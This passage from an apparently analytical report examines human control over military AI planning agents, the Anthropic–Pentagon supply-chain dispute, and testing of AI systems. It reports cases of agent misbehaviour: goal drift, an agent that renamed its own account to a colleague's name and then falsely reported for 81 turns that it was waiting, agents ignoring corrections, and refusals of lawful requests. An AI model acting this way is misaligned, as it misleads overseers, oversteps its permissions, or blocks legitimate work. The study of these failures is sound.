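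These figures do not measure how often agents catch their mistakes, because the researchers looked only at runs that failed. The tasks were also civilian, mostly answering research questions, and a language model did the annotation. But the study shows that a complete record is of little use unless someone checks the system's conclusions against it during the work.

The third step can fail even when an officer sees the problem. A captain may not have the rank to cancel a brigade's order, or the software may have no function for recalling it. In a coalition, the officer may have to ask another country's headquarters to cancel it, since each national force has its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation.

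Restoring a safe state can be harder than stopping the system. If the staff switch off the ammunition planner, it makes no further mistakes, but the guns still need shells. A safe state for a planner would be something like the last plan a person checked, with enough staff to continue planning by hand.

Returning the software to an earlier state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the reset. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", which runs from preparation and detection to remediation and recovery, but the published text never uses the term again, so it does not require anyone to carry out such a response.

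### Correcting a plan in time

The fourth step, intervening in time, can be written as a condition. Let D be the time from the fault until someone recognises it, I the time from recognition until the correction has taken effect, and H the time from the fault until the harm occurs. Control works only if

D + I < H.

Suppose an image model labels a damaged bridge as intact at 06:00. The planner routes ammunition over the bridge, a commander approves the plan at 06:30, and software sends out the orders. A liaison officer retypes the route into a neighbouring brigade's plan. At 08:30 an analyst sees a newer photograph and recognises the mistake, but by then the wrong route is in the approved plan, the orders and the neighbouring brigade's plan.

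| Where the error is | D | I | D + I | H | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own data | 2 h 30 min | 5 min | 2 h 35 min | 3 h, when it computes the next plan | Yes |
| The transport company's order | 2 h 30 min | 40 min | 3 h 10 min | 4 h, when the company's convoy reaches the bridge | Yes |
| The neighbouring brigade's order | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min | 4 h | 3 h 45 min, when the brigade's convoy reaches the bridge | No |

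The analyst fixes the planner's data in five minutes, and every screen connected to it then shows the bridge correctly. But the neighbouring brigade's convoy is still on its way to the bridge, because the staff first have to discover that the brigade has the route and then ask its commander to cancel the order. Someone who looked only at the software would wrongly conclude that control had worked.

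The headquarters has to meet the condition for every copy of the error. If the planner kept a list of everyone who had received the route, the staff might also correct the brigade's order in 40 minutes, bringing the total to 3 hours 10 minutes and stopping the convoy. Richard and colleagues similarly require that, for military AI agents, an authorised correction reach everything that depends on the wrong information within the time the mission allows. They find that this is often difficult for current systems once information has spread between agents and working sessions.

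Faster planning makes the condition harder to meet. If both convoys in the example had left an hour earlier, the analyst with the photograph would have been too late for both. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, testified in May that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Such a reduction shrinks the time in which someone might notice a mistake by chance, so detection and recall have to speed up too. A headquarters can also lengthen H by holding orders for a fixed time before releasing them, although it then loses some of the speed it bought the software to gain.

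Average detection time is a poor measure of whether a system meets the condition. If the staff usually find errors within an hour but take a day to find one in ten, the errors that take a day are the ones likely to cause harm. Some errors go unnoticed until they cause harm, and then it does not matter how quickly the staff could have intervened.

### When agents replace single answers

An AI agent takes a series of actions instead of giving one answer. Richard and colleagues argue that the whole series needs supervision, because a plan that looks acceptable may contain an unauthorised or invalid step. They reviewed 240 published testing practices, interviewed experts and reasoned from the known properties of agents, but did no experiments, so their military scenarios show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

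A planning agent can misread a commander's goal. Suppose a commander tells the agent to keep the northern batteries supplied, and overnight it moves trucks from the south to the north. It may have found a report of an attack in the north, which would make the change sensible, or it may have taken "supplied" to mean "filled to capacity". The commander sees the same change either way. If the agent did misread the goal and lower headquarters reassign their own units to match, the error spreads before anyone has asked about it.

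Agents can also carry a mistaken view of the situation from one session to the next. Some store notes between sessions so that the officer on the next shift does not have to start again. These notes contain both the agent's observations and its inferences, and may not mark which is which. Saving them does not trigger a new test either, because the software version has not changed.

Menon and colleagues produced this kind of inheritance in a trading simulation. They let GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal for 30 steps, then had other models take over from its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, although both had kept to the goal when they started from scratch. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The effect varied considerably between the trading simulation and a second one set in a hospital emergency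 room, so the numbers would not carry over directly to a military headquarters.

An agent's wrong belief can have effects outside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. Logged in as an administrator, it changed the name on its own account to Alex Turner, sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have cleared the belief but left the account with the wrong name. A military agent might similarly alter a unit's entry in a shared database and then plan around the altered entry.

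When several agents work together, one agent's error becomes another's input, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a cascading reliability failure. The risk is greater when all the agents run on the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes and are less likely to catch them. A headquarters that uses a second copy of a model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it might expect. The effect of an error also depends on how the agents are connected. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes a mathematical model in which the final effect depends on where the error enters, how each agent responds to it, and which agent's output the user reads.

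A combined plan can also be wrong even when every agent has done its part correctly. Richard and colleagues imagine separate agents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the three plans are based on different unit positions and timetables. The software has replaced the conversations in which officers from the three staff sections might have noticed the conflict.

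Agents may also act outside their authority, as AI laboratories reported of some of their own agents in 2026.

### "The Controllability Trap"

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for measuring control over military AI agents. It lists six types of failure and a measure for each. The planning examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper, whose own scenario concerns drones.

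| Failure | Example in a planning system | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent reads "keep the north supplied" as an order to empty the southern depots | Agreement between what operators meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it |
| Correction absorption | The agent confirms an order to avoid a road but reroutes only a few convoys | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
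| Belief resistance | An officer reports a bridge as destroyed, but the agent keeps using it because older images show it standing | Largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small messages commit trucks, fuel and escorts until the plan is too costly to change | Share remaining of a budget for irreversible actions |
| State divergence | An officer corrects a plan that the agent has already replaced | Time since the agent and the operator last confirmed a shared picture |
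| Cascade severance | Agents treat one another's unusual outputs as signs of tampering and stop accepting corrections | Share of agents that respond to corrections and follow their orders |

Sahoo converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1. The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six values, so good results on five measures cannot offset a bad result on the sixth. Above 0.8 the agents work normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the operator checks them more often. From 0.4 to 0.6 they may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4 they need permission for each action, and below 0.2 they go into a safe state prepared in advance. Software outside the agents enforces the limits, so the agents cannot reason their way around them.

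In the paper's worked example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, three drones accept it, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells all the drones to ignore the false target, but one makes only 40 percent of the intended change. The score drops to 0.58, and the restriction to reversible actions takes effect. The commander then resets part of that drone's stored assessments, and 45 minutes into the mission the score has recovered to 0.86.

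Nobody appears to have tested either the list of failures or the score on a real or simulated military system. Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers, and acknowledges that the six measures still need calibration. The numbers are also inconsistent. When one drone makes 40 percent of the intended change, the paper divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, but values elsewhere in the scenario imply a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the overall score would have been 0.40, on the border of the next stricter level. Whoever sets the target could therefore decide whether the drones keep working.

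The belief measure has a deeper problem, because it rewards agreement with the operator. If an officer wrongly believes that a bridge is standing and an agent has good evidence that it is not, their disagreement lowers the control score. That may be right for measuring who is in charge, but a high score does not mean that the plan is sound. The score also leaves out the timing condition. One of the six measures counts the minutes since the last shared update, but none compares the time needed to recall an order with the time before it could do harm.

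An adversary could also exploit the scheme by feeding it false data that lowers the score and forces working agents into restricted modes. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them, which would also make them harder for outsiders to review.

The evidence supports the list of failures better than it supports the score, though it comes from civilian tests. Menon and colleagues saw something close to correction absorption in some models that took over from GPT-4o-mini after the simulation's goal had changed. These models invested new money according to the new goal but kept the holdings bought under the old one. In 31 percent of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged a deviation, but none of the responses removed the faulty information or plan. Belief resistance and cascade severance remain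 largely theoretical.

### The June 2026 agent network

The Defense Department is already building agents into targeting. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, the second of seven flagship projects in its January AI strategy. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The department named two suppliers, Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

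MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the DOD's AI agents will recommend courses of action. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and units are meant to share one network of agents instead of each building its own tools. Sharing agents could make correction easier, because the department could fix a faulty agent once for everyone, but until then the fault could affect several commands at once.

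The department said in June that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The January strategy described a wider purpose for the project. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarizes it as covering agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The June statement may describe a lasting limit or one that applies only to the first version.

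Having many agents makes observation, the first step of control, difficult. A Defense Department intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that the department's staff have built more than 100,000 agents on its unclassified networks. Most of these do routine office work rather than targeting, but they show how quickly the number of agents can grow once staff can make their own.

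Army Cyber Command has taken a more gradual approach with the agents on its networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that people check the agents' work daily and allow them to do more on their own only as they prove themselves. This suits work that a person can review the same day, but it would be harder to apply to options that appear within seconds and a commander may act on within minutes.

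A Bloomberg report published by NDTV describes an April 2026 revision of the department's targeting doctrine that anticipates a further change, from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A faulty recommendation does no harm while it waits for a person's approval, but if the software acts first, a person has to recognise the fault and stop an action already under way. Agent Network's announcement includes no figure for how quickly anyone could do that.

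## Who controls the model, the state or its supplier

A headquarters can correct its data and recall its orders, but usually only the developer can retrain the language model that drafted them. The developer may also set conditions on how customers use the model. In 2026 a disagreement about such conditions led the US Defense Department to exclude Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from its supply chain. The lawsuits that followed produced detailed evidence of what a supplier can and cannot do to a model the armed forces have already installed.

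### What a supplier can shape

Much of this evidence is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which the department has used since March 2025. Most of the technical detail comes from a sworn declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government did not rebut it and relied on part of it.

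A supplier's influence begins with training, when it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to behave as intended. Nobody can predict that output exactly, so the armed forces inspect training mainly through its results. The department and its cloud providers give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with baseline results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If they reveal a problem, the department can change its instructions to the model, but only Anthropic can change the weights.

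Models refuse requests partly because of how they are trained. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. A staff officer whose request is refused can reword it or switch to another model, but a lasting fix usually needs the supplier's help.

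Filters are programs, separate from the model's weights, that check prompts and answers and can block them. The commercial version of Claude has such filters. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Because filters are separate from the weights, armed forces that run a model on their own network could in principle inspect, replace or switch off the filters.

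A usage policy is a set of contract terms, so the armed forces can read it in full and negotiate changes. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions and could not see how the department used the model.

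A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests and approves before it replaces the old one. The department therefore decides when to install a new version, while Anthropic decides what is in it.

The supplier's control over a model depends on where it runs. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy on the department's national security systems, or read the prompts people send it. If a headquarters used a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier could cut off access the same day. A headquarters with its own copy still depends on the supplier for support and later versions.

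### The demand for "any lawful use"

The department had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made this general policy by requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

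Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and it objected to surveillance mainly because AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department in January that the proposals were based on knowledge of the models' failure modes and were not meant to second-guess how it conducted operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

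The department objected to letting a company decide which lawful operations it could carry out. In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said, in remarks quoted by the radio station WFMD, that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have blocked nothing the department planned to do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would seriously constrain a commander in the middle of an operation.

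Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential.

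Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

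The department still relied on Claude in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers more broadly to "any person". Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed that case there and the section 3252 case in a district court in California.

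The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 targets covert acts such as malicious code, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties.

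The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also noted that the government's account of the risk had changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The judge replied that many defence software companies could introduce unwanted functions through an update if they chose to.

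The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

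*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI disputes, is the fullest news report on that opinion. The majority held that the law covers the risk that any person, whatever their motive, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition depends on what the company does. It also ruled that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the action did not violate the company's right to free speech.

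Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she read the word as requiring deliberate deception, which an openly stated restriction does not involve. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings do not formally conflict, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The later ruling lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It does not bar those products from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

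On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to its petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

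### Each side's best argument

Anthropic's best technical argument is that it has no control over a model once the department has installed it. The copy stays as it was when the department tested it. If the next version is worse, the department can decline to install it and buy from someone else. A contractual restriction is also easy to plan around because everyone knows about it beforehand.

The department's best argument is that it cannot stay on an old version for long because, in the D.C. Circuit's words, it cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The supplier trains each new version and has said openly which uses it opposes. Tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so an intelligence officer may first discover a refusal during an operation. The department's own January strategy increases its dependence on the supplier by requiring it to adopt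 leading models within 30 days of their release.

The two courts also emphasised different layers of control. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual. The D.C. Circuit, in a passage quoted by ETV Bharat, relied on Anthropic's statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Anthropic can train a model to refuse some requests without being able to enforce every clause of its contract. But the remedies differ, because a new contract could have removed the two restrictions, but a trained refusal would have remained until Anthropic produced a different model.

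Training makes the state dependent on every supplier in the same way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust as the only factor unique to Anthropic. The department could reasonably expect more trouble from a company that had already refused one of its requests. But a supplier that accepts every contract term could still, perhaps unknowingly, deliver a model that refuses lawful requests.

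### The terms other suppliers accepted

Other model developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic rejected, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal "safety theater". He was writing about a direct competitor on the day his company lost its largest defence customer, so his description is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

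Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the department raised the number of leading AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

| | Anthropic's final position | "All lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited by contract | Permitted where the law allows it |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited by contract | Permitted only so far as the law allows it |
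| Who interprets the limit | Both parties, under the contract | In practice the department's lawyers first, then courts where they have jurisdiction |
| Refusals learned in training | May remain | May remain |

The practical difference is largest for weapons. Directive 3000.09 allows the department to develop autonomous weapons after senior review, so a "lawful use" clause does not rule them out. On surveillance, the two sides might have agreed about most cases, but Anthropic worried about uses that are lawful only because legislators did not foresee them. A "lawful use" clause permits those uses until Congress bans them.

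### How often models refuse lawful requests

Refusals affected the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court found the department's fear reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This was probably the CDC incident, which involved the commercial model.

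PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports other refusals from the appellate record, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. It adds that Anthropic then developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work, which suggests that the refusals came from more general models. The article is partisan commentary and at one point attributes the majority opinion to the wrong judge.

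The court also considered an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Steptoe, there was evidence that Anthropic had said the operation would violate its terms. But the California order treats as undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection. In either case, the question came from an executive, so the incident is not evidence of how often the model refuses.

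A refusal rate cannot be calculated from these incidents without also knowing how many comparable requests the model answered. To measure the rate, evaluators could have staff officers write several hundred requests that military lawyers confirm are lawful, then run them on the model version and settings in use. They would count outright refusals separately from answers that leave out what the officer asked for, which can do more harm because the officer may not notice that anything is missing. The test should also include unlawful requests, because otherwise a model that complies with every request would get a perfect score.

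Even a low refusal rate could matter. Suppose a model refuses 6 of 200 lawful requests, or 3 percent. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.4 and 6.4 percent. If drafting one plan takes 20 requests and each independently has a 3 percent chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent. In practice, refusals would probably cluster around certain subjects, so a targeting cell might see them daily while a convoy planner never sees one. Evaluators should therefore report the rate for each kind of task.

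### NSPM-11's supplier clauses

Three months after the designation, the White House turned the department's concern into a general rule. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

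The wording leaves unclear whether government approval permits only modifications or also a capability to disable the system. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies the exception to both. Under the stricter reading, a supplier could not have the power to shut down a malfunctioning AI agent, even with the agency's consent.

A contract can forbid a supplier from shutting off a model, but the supplier would still have the technical ability to do so if the model runs on its servers. An agency would then also need a technical safeguard, such as running its own copy. As the California court described it, Claude Gov already came close to meeting the rule, because Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed.

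It is also unclear whether a refusal learned in training counts as a capability to "prevent use". If it does, almost any commercial language model could break the rule. A narrower reading would cover only what a supplier can do after the government has accepted a model. A refusal already present during testing would then be a product defect rather than interference.

The Defense Department and other agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. A single refusal or hard negotiation would not seem to meet that test. An agency can terminate for default, if the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

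Agencies may grant waivers of up to one year for reasons such as operational needs or testing. The head of the agency must report each waiver in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Waivers are necessary because terminating a contract can cause the same loss the rule is meant to prevent. If a headquarters has built its planning around one model, it loses that model whether the company withdraws it or the government cancels the contract.

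The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes termination as the backstop to a ban on "kill switches". As another protection, the memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to revise their procurement processes so that they can quickly bring in models from multiple vendors. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum directs no money to assurance and names no office responsible for it.

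### The "unbiased AI" contract terms

In October 2026 the Defense Department issued guidance on a different kind of control over suppliers. The department told contracting officials to include two principles in contracts for large language models, according to MeriTalk. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate answers to favour an ideological position. The principles come from Executive Order 14319 and a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office.

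Suppliers may have to provide usage policies, model documentation and a way for users to report suspect answers. For riskier uses, officials can also ask about training, content moderation and other controls on the model's output. This information could help with the inspection problem, because a buyer who knows which subjects the developer trained a model to avoid can test those first. The guidance also covers subcontractors and lets officials tailor the language to each purchase.

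If the department sends written notice that an output appears to violate the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond. This deadline applies only to the reply, and retraining the model could take much longer. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department can act against a supplier that fails to make a required correction. But a headquarters that has to correct a convoy order within hours cannot wait 15 business days, so its staff would still have to stop using the faulty output themselves.

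MeriTalk's report leaves it unclear whether the clause applies to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence or for command and control of forces, and almost certainly include Maven. Executive Order 14319 told the budget office to make exceptions for such systems as appropriate, but MeriTalk mentions neither an exception for them nor a provision explicitly covering them. NSPM-11 has its own ban on ideological bias, but its published text contains no 15-day procedure. That deadline may therefore apply to a model that drafts office correspondence but not to one that helps plan operations.

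### Decision sovereignty and the right to replace a model

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) use the Anthropic dispute to argue that a state should keep "decision sovereignty", meaning control of six elements of any decision that AI supports, even if it buys the models. Applying their list to Claude Gov, as the California order describes it, shows how far control was already divided.

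| Element | What the state should control | Who controlled it with Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The department, apart from the two prohibited uses |
| Routing | Which models, fallbacks and reviewers handle each task | The department and the contractors that built Claude into their products |
| Version | Replacement, return to an older version and timing of upgrades | The department approved each version; only Anthropic could make a new one |
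| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use and when to refer a case upwards | Divided, since Anthropic trained the model and negotiated the limits on use |
| Audit | Logs, origins of data and records that explain an output | The department held the prompts; knowledge of the training stayed with Anthropic |
| Action | Final approval of a recommendation | The department |

The department mostly controlled policy and action, while the supplier mainly influenced version and constraint. Wei and Shu point out that a person can approve every decision and still lack real control if a supplier determines which options reach that person. They also describe how staff gradually get used to what a model won't do and stop asking for it, a change that no contract clause would reveal.

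One proposed remedy for dependence on a supplier is to treat models as replaceable parts. State-owned software would assign tasks, convert each model's output into a common format, apply the rules on use and keep the logs. If a supplier withdrew, a headquarters could connect another model or continue with reduced functions. An ammunition planner, for example, could keep its optimiser and approval rules while a different language model wrote the orders.

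The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It promotes a proprietary design but withholds the internal methods as trade secrets, and one of its two authors belongs to an institute named after the design. Replacing a model is also harder than the scheme implies, because two models can return orders in the same format and still interpret a commander's instruction differently. Even under a presidential order, the department allowed itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

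Contracts can make a model easier to replace. Wei and Shu note that guidance on public-sector purchasing already recommends control over versions, the right to return to an earlier version, and evaluation of new versions before use. An armed force could also require the supplier to support an old version for a fixed period and to correct serious faults by a deadline. If the supplier cannot correct a fault, the armed force needs either permission to modify the model or a second model ready for use. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are easier to modify, but the armed force then has to retrain and retest them itself.

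With eight cleared vendors, the department has more alternatives than it had in February. But Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match. A second model could therefore be available on the network before anyone has checked that it can replace the first.

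## Testing a system before and after it is fielded

Before a headquarters can rely on a model, whether its first or a replacement, someone has to run it under realistic conditions, judge the results and take responsibility for whatever the tests missed. The Defense Department calls this work test, evaluation, verification and validation. Each term answers a different question about a system such as the ammunition planner:

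- **Verification.** Did the developers build what the specification required? If the specification limits each truck to its rated load, an engineer checks that no plan exceeds the limit.
- **Validation.** Does the system meet its users' real need? The planner could satisfy every line of the specification and still be useless if nobody specified that drivers have to sleep.
- **Test.** What does the system do under known conditions? Testers give it 100 supply problems and record the plans.
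- **Evaluation.** Are the results good enough for the mission? Ninety-five usable plans in 100 might be enough for a training exercise but not for a siege.

### Three approval steps

Developmental testing comes first. The programme office and the supplier run it while the system is still changing, to find faults early. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage.

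Operational testing then examines whether ordinary troops can carry out missions with the system in realistic conditions. Each military service has an independent agency for this testing, so that the people who built or bought a system are not the ones who evaluate it. The Department of Defense sets out the general rules in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and the rules for AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

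The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves, because developers could otherwise fit the model to the test, perhaps without meaning to. This hidden set shares no examples with the others, includes situations unlike the training data and allows for erroneous inputs. Testers also have to evaluate the people and the software together, including how usable the system is and how often it does things nobody intended.

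The last step is cybersecurity authorisation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity testing to involve representative users and a realistic environment, which can include the help desk and other systems that exchange data with the one under test. An authorising official reviews the evidence and decides whether the system may run on a military network. This approval concerns the security of the system and the network, and does not show that the planner chooses good roads.

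Different officials accept different parts of the remaining risk. The authorising official accepts the cybersecurity risk. Under the department's safety standard, a programme manager may accept low and medium safety risks, but only the service's top acquisition official may accept high ones. The official in charge of the purchase decides whether to field the system, and commanders decide how to use it. CSET recommends that commanders specify the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision-support system.

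The department's January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which, as Kane and Chaudhry explain, can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapon programmes, but it could waive a rule that exists only in a department manual.

### Why language models are hard to test

The Department of Defense manual on AI testing does not apply to generative AI. Its 2024 text concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, and the department planned to update it once procedures for newer kinds of AI matured. Maven's image classifiers are therefore the kind of AI the manual covers, but its language models are not, although an analyst may use both on the same screen.

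A language model that drafts resupply orders is harder to score than an image classifier that labels bridges as damaged or intact, because an order has no single correct answer. Three experienced officers would write three different orders, all acceptable, and might disagree about which of the model's drafts they would sign. Testers can check some things automatically, such as whether the draft names a real road and gives the right quantities. For the rest, they need human graders with agreed criteria, which makes each trial slow. A second language model could grade faster, but it might miss the mistakes the first one makes.

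The range of tasks is also open-ended, because staff officers can type anything into a chat window, including requests outside the model's approved use. A good score on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another.

Outputs also vary because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a sound order on one run and a faulty one on the next. If a model gets a particular order right 19 times in 20, a single trial will miss the problem 95 percent of the time. Testers therefore have to repeat each request as well as try different ones.

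The system's behaviour can change after testing even if nobody retrains the model. For example, if the software starts giving the model stock reports from an ally that counts ammunition in pallets instead of rounds, the model's summaries may be wrong. For reasons like this, Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative AI has made the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that good technical scores may not lead to better operations. For example, a model that writes more accurate summaries might not help the staff deliver any more ammunition.

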